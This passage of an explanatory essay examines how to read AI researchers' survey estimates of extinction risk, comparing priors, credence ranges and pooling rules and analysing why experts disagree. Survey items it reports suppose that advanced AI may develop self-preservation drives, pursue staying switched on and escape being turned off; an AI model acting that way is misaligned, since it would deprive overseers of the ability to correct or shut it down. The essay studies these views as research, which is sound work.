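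Her first reason is that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. If that were true, it would be a good reason for the public to relax, but the surveys show that it is false. Unlike the argument for adopting the 5%, this reason requires only that the researchers reported their opinions honestly, not that they are good at forecasting.

The 2023 survey refutes the claim that nobody in the field is worried, even if its respondents weren't typical. About 1,030 of them gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That is more than one in 20 of all the researchers invited, so the claim would be false even if everyone who didn't respond saw no danger at all. This minimum is too low to refute the claim that most people in the field aren't worried.

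The surveys still give some people a reason to raise their credence. Suppose someone would put the chance of extinction at 2% if they had no idea what researchers thought, but they assume that researchers see no danger. They think such reassurance would be 20 times as likely if AI were going to turn out safe as if it weren't, so they divide their odds by 20 and get about 0.1%. When they learn that researchers have given no such reassurance, they should go back to 2%. Going from there to 5% would require treating the researchers' numbers as evidence of the actual risk, which the critics say nobody should do. Someone whose 0.1% rests on their own argument, such as that machines will never have goals, doesn't have to change it on these grounds.

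Grace's second reason is that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology is betting on the size of the benefits and harms, even if it writes down no probabilities. She would rather use the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that governments can avoid much of the guessing by choosing policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones. But they also say in the 2024 essay that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, and they have no track record for that judgment either. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander observed that the uncertainty applies in both directions, so a good policy should also help if the risk is high. Grace is right that policymakers can't avoid guessing altogether, but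 that doesn't favour any particular number. A government could act on the surveys by paying for better research without adopting the 5%.

### What is left if the critics are right

A modest person who accepts the critics' argument and stops counting the researchers' answers as evidence about extinction still needs some other reason to put their credence below 5%. They can fall back on a prior, hold a range of credences or suspend judgment.

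A prior is the credence a person starts with before considering the evidence in question. One traditional way to set a prior is to give every possibility the same probability, but the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If they are extinction and survival, extinction gets 50%. If they are the five outcomes in the overall-impact question, each gets 20%, which is four times the researchers' median for the worst outcome.

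Humanity has survived every powerful new technology so far, which seems to support a much lower prior, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody could have observed any other record. The estimate also depends on which technologies are counted. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a first disaster at 1 / (n + 2) after n trials without one, which is 5% if 18 earlier technologies are comparable and 0.1% if 998 are. Choosing which ones to count means choosing a reference class, which the critics say doesn't exist. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal similarly says that a trend based on deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but would describe current AI, not the future technology people worry about.

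A person can hold a range of credences instead of choosing one prior. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommends something similar in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He imagines that someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star and at most four do, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief, and leaves it possible to degree 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. Based on the visible sides alone, the probability of a star is 1/3.

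For AI, Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1:

Belief = C  
Plausibility = C + I  
Probability = C / (C + N)

An expert with no ignorance who says 5% assigns 0.05 to extinction and 0.95 to no extinction, so Belief and Plausibility are both 5%. An expert who assigns 0.001 to extinction, 0.019 to no extinction and 0.98 to ignorance also gives a probability of 5%, but with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 98.1%. If the critics are right that nobody has any evidence either way, all the weight goes to ignorance. Belief is then 0, Plausibility is 100%, and the formula for the probability divides zero by zero. Lohn warns that these numbers are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that Belief and Plausibility aren't always the lower and upper limits of a probability. But he expects that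 admitting ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large" plausibility numbers.

A much narrower range doesn't guarantee a low credence either. Someone might think the right figure is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. If they needed a single number to make a decision, they would use the mean, which is about 2.2%. Nearly all of that comes from the highest figure.

Finally, a person can suspend judgment and hold no credence about extinction. People sometimes describe their view this way when they actually think the risk is negligible. In his Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander mocks this move from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". A credence of 0.1% is a strong opinion, since it means odds of 999 to 1 against. Someone who has suspended judgment can't offer those odds or reassure anyone else.

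Ignorance doesn't force people to take every wild possibility seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI extinction to an alien invasion, which governments sensibly ignore. But a low credence in an invasion rests on evidence, since people have watched the skies for a long time without seeing any sign of one. In the case of AI, several companies are openly trying to build systems that surpass humans. There may be good reasons to think this will end safely, but anyone who relies on them for a low number is no longer arguing from ignorance, and needs to justify that number just as the critics demand that researchers justify theirs.

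## Median, mean or another average

Anyone who defers to the researchers still has to combine hundreds of different probabilities into one, and the choice of average can change the result more than threefold. Philosophers and statisticians call this pooling. Dietrich and List (2014) conclude in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that no single rule suits every case, because the right one depends on what information people had when they formed their opinions. Even a reader who picks the median out of habit is therefore making an assumption about the researchers.

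### Ten answers and four kinds of average

Suppose ten researchers put the chance of extinction at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70%. Like the survey results, this panel has some zeros, many low answers and a few high ones.

With an even number of answers, the median is the midpoint of the middle two. Here both are 5%, so the median is 5%.

The linear pool with equal weights is the ordinary mean, which is 15.3% for the panel. The two highest estimates make up nearly three quarters of the sum.

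A trimmed mean leaves out the same number of answers at each end and averages the rest. For this panel, leaving out one answer at each end gives 10.4%, leaving out two gives 7.2%, and leaving out three gives 5.5%. Leaving out four gives the median, which is the mean with as much trimming as possible. Trimming lowers the result here because the highest answers are much farther from the middle than the lowest ones.

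The geometric mean of odds uses odds instead of probabilities. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. One multiplies the odds of all n people together, takes the nth root and converts the result back:

odds = p / (1 − p)  
pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)  
pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

Averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds, gives the same result. Zero has no logarithm, so the method fails when someone answers 0%, and one has to replace each zero with a small number. The choice of number greatly affects the average, as the table shows.

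| Rule | Pooled value for the panel |
|---|---|
| Median | 5% |
| Linear pool | 15.3% |
| Trimmed mean, without the top and bottom answer | 10.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds, with 0.1% for each zero | 4.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds, with 0.0001% for each zero | 1.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds, without the two zeros | 10.1% |

### If one of them is right

The linear pool is the right rule if one researcher has the correct probability, the others add nothing, and the reader has no idea which one is correct. Each of the ten answers then has a one-in-ten chance of being correct, so the best estimate is their mean. Alex Mennen defends the linear pool on these grounds in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Mennen also argues that probabilities are the right scale for decisions, because the expected harm from a danger is proportional to its probability. Whether the most worried researcher says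 20% or 70% therefore matters far more than whether the least worried says 0.1% or 0.0001%.

The linear pool gives worried people a lot of influence. If one researcher in ten says 70%, the pool can't be lower than 7%, even if the other nine say zero. One commenter on Mennen's essay objects with the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and the tenth puts it at one in 10. The linear pool is then about one in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain.

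Another commenter replies with a case where the numbers are the same but the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate how likely they are to catch, within a year, a virus whose genome contains a certain sequence. Nine conclude from the sequence's length that a match is very unlikely. The tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19. Any averaging formula gives the same result in both cases, because they differ only in how people arrived at their numbers.

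Extinction from AI isn't much like either case, since nobody can calculate the answer or look it up. It is more realistic to assume that researchers hold a few rival pictures of advanced AI, such as an ordinary technology or something people may lose control of, and that one picture is roughly correct, than to assume that exactly one of the 1,321 people who answered the general question is right. Each picture's weight should then be the chance that it is correct, and the number of researchers who hold it is only a rough guide to that chance. In the panel, the three most worried people average 43.3% and the other seven average 3.3%. Someone who thinks the two groups equally likely to be right should put the probability of extinction at 23.3%, well above the linear pool.

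Dietrich and List think the linear pool is defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth. It gives everyone a say, and can give competent people a larger one, but it may not make proper use of the information behind people's opinions. Their argument supports using the linear pool to report what the field thinks, which is a different task from choosing one's own credence.

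### If they share their evidence

The geometric mean of odds suits a group of people who have all seen the same evidence and interpret it with random errors that are symmetric in log-odds, meaning that someone is as likely to quadruple the correct odds as to quarter them. Suppose the correct reading of the evidence is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Someone who quadruples those odds says 17.4%, and someone who quarters them says 1.3%. The arithmetic mean of these two probabilities is 9.3%, almost twice the correct figure, while the geometric mean of odds gives exactly 5%. If researchers err in this way about a small risk, the arithmetic mean will be too high however many of them answer.

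Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling for people with the same information, partly because it gives the same result whether they learn something new before or after pooling. This property is called external Bayesianity, and linear pooling, which takes the arithmetic mean, lacks it. Suppose Ana gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 90% chance of ever existing and, if it does, a 20% chance of ending in disaster. Ben gives HLMI a 50% chance and disaster, if HLMI comes, a 2% chance. Then HLMI arrives. If they average their views at that point, they get an 11% chance of disaster. If they had averaged beforehand, they would have given HLMI a 70% chance and HLMI followed by disaster a 9.5% chance, so when it arrived they would put the chance of disaster at 9.5 / 70, or 13.6%. Pooling with the geometric mean of odds gives 6.7% in either order.

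The mismatch isn't necessarily a fault of the linear pool. Ana thought HLMI much more likely than Ben did, so its arrival is evidence that she is the better forecaster. Starting with equal weights and adjusting them in proportion to the probability each gave to HLMI raises Ana's weight to 9/14, and averaging afterwards then also gives 13.6%. The geometric mean of odds gives the same result in either order only if the weights stay fixed, so anyone who finds it natural to trust successful forecasters more has less reason to value this property.

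Mennen thinks averaging log-odds is never correct. A commenter replied with a simulation in which all the experts look at the same developing evidence, but each at a different, randomly chosen time. Those who look later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities. Averaging log-odds gives extreme answers more weight, and it beat averaging probabilities in the simulation. Mennen accepted that log-odds did better here for good reasons.

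Much of what machine-learning researchers know about the risk is public, so it is fairly reasonable to assume they share the same evidence. It is harder to judge whether their errors are symmetric, because that depends on what the people who answered 0% meant.

### The zeros

In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome 0%. Some may have thought it impossible, while others were probably rounding down. The difference hardly affects the mean, which would rise by only 0.1 percentage points even if all of them meant 0.4%.

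The published shares allow a rough estimate of the geometric mean of odds. Suppose the 27% or so of respondents who answered above 0% but below 10% all said 4%, and the 48% who answered at least 10% all said 27%. These assumptions reproduce the actual mean of 14%. The geometric mean of odds is then about 4.5% if each zero is replaced with 0.1%, and about 0.8% if each is replaced with 0.0001%. The true values are probably a little lower, because answers varied within each group.

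A respondent who enters 0 in a quick survey probably hasn't concluded that the chance is below one in a million. Replacing each zero with 0.1% seems closer to what most of these respondents would say if pressed, though the answers don't confirm this. Leaving the zeros out is worse because it drops the least worried quarter of respondents while keeping the most worried.

### If their evidence is independent

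All the averages so far lie between the lowest and the highest answer, but as Lewis's example of the two coins showed, the best pooled value may not when people have separate evidence. Suppose a doctor is 97% confident in a dosage, and an equally good colleague who has worked it out separately is 96% confident. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, although the colleague has just confirmed the answer. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, take this case from Christensen and propose a rule they call Upco, which multiplies the odds without taking a root:

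pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ

The doctor's confidence then rises to 99.9%. Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule as a shortcut for people who can't work out in full what other people's opinions are evidence of. According to the abstract of *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), laypeople can sometimes use the rule to settle disagreements between experts.

Upco combines small probabilities into much smaller ones. Two researchers who each say 5% end up at about 0.3%, and the panel, with each zero replaced by 0.1%, ends up at about one in 40 trillion. These results assume that everyone would have said 50% before seeing any evidence, so an answer of 5% means strong evidence of safety. Mennen shows how much the starting probability matters. If two experts start at 50% and separate evidence lowers each of them to 25%, together they should believe 10%. If they start at 10% and separate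 evidence raises each of them to 25%, they should believe 50%.

In general, if everyone starts from odds of s, each person's evidence has multiplied their odds by o / s, and the pooled odds are:

pooled odds = s × (o₁ / s) × (o₂ / s) × … × (oₙ / s)

The panel's pooled value is 0.8% if the starting point is 5%, but over 99.99% if it is 1%. The second figure is so high because most of the ten panelists have moved up from 1%, and the rule treats each move as separate evidence. Neither figure is credible for people who have largely read the same arguments. Easwaran and colleagues point out that the rule counts shared evidence several times.

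Forecasters often use a milder version called extremizing. They take the geometric mean of odds and raise it to a power greater than 1, which pushes the pooled probability away from 50%. In *Aggregating forecasts*, the forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds and reports that Satopää and colleagues found the best power to be between 1.16 and 3.92. In a later theoretical paper, Neyman and Roughgarden arrive at about 1.73 for large groups, assuming that each extra forecaster adds less new information than the one before.

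The result here also depends on the starting point. The next table shows the panel's pooled value after a power of 1.73 is used to push it away from each of three starting points, again with 0.1% in place of each zero. Without any push, the pooled value is 4.2%.

| Starting point | Panel's pooled value after extremizing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 11.3% |

Extremizing can make the pooled value much lower or much higher, depending on what researchers would have believed before they had any evidence about AI. Nobody knows what that prior belief was, and the researchers' evidence is far from independent, so there is little reason to extremize their answers.

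### How the rules perform on questions with known answers

Satopää and colleagues (2014) tested these rules on about 1,300 people's forecasts for 69 geopolitical questions whose outcomes are now known. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the median or the linear pool, and extremizing improved it further.

Results from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are similar. The table gives Brier scores for 899 yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better.

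| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.138 |
| Median | 0.134 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 |
| Same, extremized away from 50% | 0.126 |
| Same, extremized away from 36% | 0.120 |

The answer was yes for 36% of these questions, and the last row confirms that extremizing works better from a realistic starting point like this than from 50%. The row slightly overstates the benefit, because nobody could have known the 36% in advance. Critics point out that extremizing helps only when a group is underconfident, and that Metaculus forecasters have become much less underconfident since 2020.

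The three ordinary averages differ only slightly. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved each of them by more than those differences, and brought even the linear pool down to 0.122. For these questions, how the forecasts were weighted mattered more than which average was used.

These tests favour the geometric mean of odds, but they are weak evidence about how to average extinction probabilities. Unlike the surveyed researchers, the people on Metaculus chose to forecast, could revise their answers and later learned the outcomes. A Brier score is also a poor test of how a rule handles very small probabilities, because the difference between 1% and 0.01% barely affects it.

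### What the median protects against

Some survey answers are careless. When AI Impacts cleaned the 2022 data, it discarded some impossible answers to the timing questions, such as a lower probability of reaching a milestone by a later year. Other answers may be strategic, since a respondent who wants the public to worry can write 90% without believing it. The median limits the effect of such answers, because an answer of 90% counts only as one more answer above the middle. As long as fewer than half of the answers are bad, the median stays within the range of the good ones.

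The mean is high mainly because many people gave high answers, and bad answers probably don't explain most of the gap between it and the median. Suppose some of the 1,321 people who answered the general question wrote 90% when they meant 5%. It would take 16 such errors to raise the mean by one percentage point, and about 174, or 13% of all respondents, to raise it from 5% to 16.2%. There is no sign that most of the people who gave high answers were careless or dishonest.

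The median also has the advantage of not depending on the scale, since ordering people by probability, odds or log-odds puts the same person in the middle. If researchers' errors are symmetric in log-odds, the median therefore estimates the same quantity as the geometric mean of odds, without requiring a decision about how to treat answers of zero. The median and the geometric mean are 5% and 4.2% for the panel, and 5% and roughly 4.5% for the overall-impact question in 2022. Someone who thinks the researchers are interpreting shared evidence with random errors can reasonably use the median as a more robust substitute for the geometric mean of odds.

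A disadvantage of the median is that it doesn't reflect how large the estimates of the most worried researchers are, which anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster would want to know.

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the median and the mean, and it makes sense if a few answers at each end are worthless and the linear pool is right for the rest. But the reader has to decide how many answers to leave out, and with answers as lopsided as these, that choice largely determines the result.

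### Which formal properties each rule has

Theorists also compare pooling rules by working out which desirable properties each rule has. Genest and Zidek's 1986 review covers the early results, and Dietrich still calls it an excellent reference. The next table covers four properties that matter for the survey. "Keeps agreement" means that if everyone gives the same probabilities for all the outcomes, the pooled probabilities match them.

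| Rule | Keeps agreement | Pooled probabilities add to 100% | New shared evidence can come before or after pooling | Works with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Geometric mean of odds | Yes | Only after rescaling | Yes | No |
| Median | Yes | No | Yes, for yes-or-no questions | Yes |
| Trimmed mean | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Upco | No | Only after rescaling | No | No |

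Mennen argues against the geometric mean of odds with an example in which exactly one of three events must happen. Three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. By symmetry each event should get one third, which is what the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, so the probabilities add up to 97.5% instead of 100%.

Rescaling solves that problem, but the pooled chance of an outcome then depends on how finely the question divides the alternatives. Suppose one researcher gives 10% to a bad outcome, 80% to a good one and 10% to a neutral one, while another gives 10%, 10% and 80%. If the only options were "bad" and "not bad", the geometric mean of odds would give the bad outcome 10%. Pooling all three outcomes geometrically and rescaling gives it 15%, because the researchers' disagreement about the other two lowers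 their geometric means, and rescaling then raises all three figures so that they sum to 100%. Applied to the five-part overall-impact question, this method could raise the probability of the worst outcome merely because respondents disagreed about the good ones.

Dietrich and List describe a theorem showing that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools preserve agreement among respondents, produce a proper set of probabilities, and make the pooled chance of each event depend solely on the chances people gave to that event. This strongly supports using the linear pool for the overall-impact question. The theorem doesn't apply to the extinction questions, where there are only two possible outcomes: extinction (or something as bad) happens, or it doesn't.

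### Why the five medians don't add up

In 2022, the medians on the overall-impact question were 10, 20, 15, 10 and 5%, from the best outcome to the worst. They add up to 60% rather than 100%, which is even less than the 75% in 2023.

The medians can add up to less than 100% when people disagree about which outcome is most likely. If three people each give 80% to a different one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the other two, every outcome gets one answer of 80% and two of 10%. The median for each outcome is therefore 10%, and the three medians add up to 30%.

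Rescaling the five medians to add up to 100% gives a coherent forecast and raises the probability of the worst outcome from 5% to 8.3% in 2022 and to 6.7% in 2023. This is a rough fix, because it distributes the missing probability in proportion to the medians, and there is no particular reason to think it belongs there. But it shows that the 5% is low partly because the median is a poor way to divide probability among several outcomes. The means in 2022 were 24, 26, 18, 17 and 14%, which add up to 100% apart from rounding.

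The extinction questions don't have this problem. If the median for extinction is 5%, the median for its absence is 95%.

### Round numbers

People tend to answer in round numbers, which statisticians call heaping. On the overall-impact question in 2023, about 540 people, a fifth of the total, gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them presumably wrote exactly 5%. When so many answers share one value, the median can stay there while opinion shifts a good deal, then jump after a small further shift.

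The median was 5% in 2022, when 48% of the 559 respondents gave at least 10%. If about a dozen more people had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled, and the medians across the surveys would have been 5%, 10% and 5%. A similarly small difference did double the median between two of the extinction questions in 2023. The share of people who gave at least 10% was 47% for the general question and 51% for the loss-of-control question, so the medians were 5% and 10%. The means differed much less in proportion.

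One can partly correct for heaping by assuming that people who write 5% hold views spread evenly between 2.5% and 7.5%. The overall-impact median for 2023 is then about 4.5%. If the heap at 5% was equally large in 2022, the median for that year was about 7%. The correction is rough, but it suggests that the median fell between the two surveys, as the mean did, even though the reported median stayed at 5%.

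### What the survey team does

The survey team uses different averages for different questions. To estimate when researchers expect HLMI, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, showing how the probability rises over the years, and then took the mean of the curves, a method known as linear pooling. This gave their forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. For extinction they report both the median and the mean, but the median became the well-known figure. If journalists had used the mean for extinction too, they would have quoted 9% or 16%.

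Analysing the timing answers also requires judgement, both in fitting the curves and in combining them, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* That reanalysis covers timing, not extinction, but it came with open-source code that anyone can use to analyse the data in other ways, according to AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

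### The range of defensible figures

The last table lists the pooled values for the real answers. Only the overall-impact figures are conditional on HLMI. A dash means that the combination doesn't apply or that the published figures are too sparse to estimate it.

| Rule | Overall impact, 2022 | Overall impact, 2023 | General extinction question, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
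| Median, rescaled | 8.3% | 6.7% | – |
| Linear pool | 14% | 9% | 16.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds, 0.1% for each zero | about 4.5% | – | – |
| Geometric mean of odds, 0.0001% for each zero | about 0.8% | – | – |

A reader who thinks the researchers have similar evidence and differ mostly because of random error should take a figure of about 4% or 5%. A reader who thinks they hold conflicting views of AI, and can't tell which is right, should take the linear pool, which is between 9% and 16% depending on the question and the year. An average as low as 1% requires treating every 0% answer as a considered judgement that the chance is about one in a million.

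## What the wide disagreement among researchers implies

Which average to use depends partly on why the researchers disagree. Most of them may be poor at estimating the chance of extinction, so that their errors scatter the answers. They may have different beliefs about what advanced AI will be like and how people will deal with it. They may also read the question differently, so that people who seem to disagree are answering different questions.

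Averaging researchers' answers partly cancels random errors, but not errors that come from a mistaken model. If half the researchers have the wrong model, surveying more people from both groups won't bring the average closer to the answer the right model gives. And if respondents read the question differently, the average combines estimates of different things.

### The shape of the answers

In 2023 the answers to the overall-impact question varied so much that most respondents must have been some way off. If one divides the answers into ranges at 5%, 10% and 25%, the largest group, about 42% of respondents, falls below 5%. So whichever range contains the right figure, at least 58% of respondents missed it. Grace and colleagues see such spreads as a sign that the researchers aren't accurate forecasters, though they add that an average of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate.

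Some answers look overconfident even without comparing them to others. In the 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, 11% of respondents assigned a combined probability of 100% to the two good outcomes, leaving none for a neutral or bad one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports the result, suggests that this may be overconfidence. A researcher would have to know a great deal about a technology that doesn't exist yet to rule out even a mildly bad outcome.

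AI researchers disagree with each other, but most are also individually uncertain, so the field doesn't divide neatly into people who expect disaster and people who dismiss it. In 2023, 64% of those surveyed gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave the extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

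Researchers also disagree about the best outcome. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a mean of 23% and a median of 10% for "extremely good", so a minority must have given it a very high probability. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds it absurd that respondents gave an average of 21% to a "more or less neutral" outcome, because machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people would hardly leave the world as it was. Researchers who gave "neutral" a high probability may have been picturing a much weaker technology than the survey defined.

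The wide spread of answers slightly reduces the concern about double counting, because the answers would be closer together if most respondents had borrowed their figure from the same source. Separate groups of respondents could still each have borrowed from a different source.

Comparing each person's 2023 answers to the overall-impact and extinction questions could help to separate the explanations for the spread. AI Impacts describes this pairing of questions as a check on people's views. If the same people gave high answers to both, carelessness would explain little of the spread. If one person's two answers differed about as much as answers from two different people, most of the spread would be noise or misreading. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised data online, so anyone can make the comparison.

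### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most invitees had written papers for NeurIPS, and the others included PhD students and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also attended. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

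Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from 42 interviews in which AI experts responded to the standard arguments about the risk. The table shows five of the statements, slightly shortened.

| Statement | Agreed | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
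| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

People who agreed with one of the last three statements tended to agree with the other two. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". The opposite outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", combines the first two statements. People with the tool outlook also tended to want advanced AI sooner.

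These differences in how people think AI will work would naturally lead to different extinction probabilities. But Field's evidence for two worldviews is a set of correlations, some as low as 0.25, and correlations can't show that there are two separate groups. The academics' average ratings for the last four statements are all close to 3, the midpoint of the scale. Those averages would fit a continuous range of opinion, with many people in the middle, just as well as they fit two camps.

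People chosen for their disagreement are further apart. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute reported that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Random error is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between two groups.

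Some respondents may have no model behind their answers. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* argues that most machine-learning researchers who aren't worried have a vague sense that things go well by default and that nothing needs to change until the evidence is overwhelming, rather than confident beliefs that imply AI will go well. If so, many low answers deserve less weight than a worked-out argument would. The same could be true of high answers. One reader of Zvi's post suspects that respondents were mainly expressing an emotional attachment to one side of the debate.

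### Whether better-informed researchers should count for more

Many of Field's respondents didn't know basic AI safety concepts. One is instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Similarly, 58% had never heard of scalable oversight (methods of supervising AI systems more capable than people) or knew only the name.

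Respondents who knew these concepts tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

The link between unfamiliarity with safety concepts and doubt about the risks is weaker than this suggests. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Only about 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, and many of them were probably safety researchers, nearly all of whom reject the claim about turning AIs off. People can also have an idea without knowing its technical name. About half of the respondents expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation,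 although most didn't know the term for the argument behind it. The safety researchers knew less than the others about some standard machine-learning concepts, so either side could attribute the other's views to ignorance.

The 2023 survey found a similar pattern among far more people. On the extinction questions, researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought "little" or "very little" about it.

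Readers should ignore a more dramatic comparison in Grace and colleagues' appendix, which reports that 71% of the more thoughtful group put the probability of the extremely bad outcome above 10%, against 34% of the less thoughtful group. Another table in the same appendix gives both groups a median of 5%, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The shares also don't fit the full results. They imply that about 1,000 people in the two groups answered above 10%, but only about 1,030 of all respondents answered 10% or more. Fewer than 30 of the 970 or so people outside the two groups could then have answered above 10%.

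A modest person has some reason to give extra weight to researchers who have thought more about the question, since thinking about a question usually helps people answer it. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comparing AI researchers to software developers, who aren't necessarily experts in cybersecurity.

The main objection is that people may think about the risk because they were already worried about it. Grace and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and Lewis discounts the views of philosophers of religion for a similar reason.

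A small selection effect could produce this result. Across the three extinction questions, about 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Suppose that thinking about the risk changes nobody's mind, but people who give at least 10% are 15% more likely than the others to have thought about it a lot. About half of those who had thought a lot would then give at least 10%, so their median would be close to 10%.

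Researchers who had thought more about the subject also gave the extremely good outcome a higher median probability, 15% compared with 10% among those who had thought less. If only fear had led them to the subject, they would more likely have given it a lower one. An interest in dramatic possibilities, both good and bad, would explain the pattern, and so would learning that advanced AI could be very powerful.

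Field also ran a small experiment on whether exposure to the arguments causes worry. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were about dangers from advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Views moved slightly towards concern, but the change wasn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence against learning as the explanation, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 per text.

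A reader can reasonably give the more thoughtful researchers a little extra weight, but the effect is limited. Deferring only to them would move the reader's estimate from 5% to 9%, a smaller change than switching from the median to the mean.

### How stable the credence is

Wide disagreement among researchers makes one's credence more likely to change later, but it doesn't show that the risk is exaggerated. If the researchers are unreliable, the true risk could be higher than their average as easily as lower. Someone who expects further evidence to lower their credence on balance should lower it now. Without that expectation, disagreement alone gives them no reason to change it.

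In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2023) calls a credence resilient if further thought or evidence is unlikely to change it much. He compares the chance that a coin will land heads with the chance that the time is before noon in a place he has never heard of. Both are about 50%. More research would barely change the first, but a few seconds online would move the second to nearly 0% or 100%.

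Two imaginary panels show how this applies to experts. In the united panel, everyone says there is a 15% chance of extinction. They all share one model, in which the outcome depends on accidents that nobody can foresee. In the divided panel, 15% of the members are nearly certain of extinction and the rest put it near zero. The linear pool is 15% for both panels. Now suppose new evidence appears that is four times as likely if the worried members of the divided panel have the right model as if the others do. The odds on their model were 15 to 85, so they become:

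(15 × 4) to 85 = 60 to 85, or about 41%

| Evidence | United panel | Divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 15% | 15% |
| Four to one for the worried model | 15% | 41% |
| Four to one against it | 15% | 4% |

The united panel stays at 15% because its members don't hold either of the two models that the evidence distinguishes. If every member had instead said 15% because they were torn between those two models, they should all move to 41% as well. A credence can therefore be unstable even when everyone gives similar answers. Many researchers seem to be unsure in this way, since 64% saw a chance of both extremes.

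The surveyed researchers are less divided than the second panel. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general extinction question gave at least 10%. If this more worried group averaged 32% and the rest averaged 2%, the overall mean would be about 16%, close to the survey's actual mean. Evidence favouring the worried group's model by four to one would raise the pooled credence to about 25%, and equally strong evidence against it would lower it to about 7%. These estimates assume that each group has a single model and that the group's share of respondents is the initial probability that its model is right.

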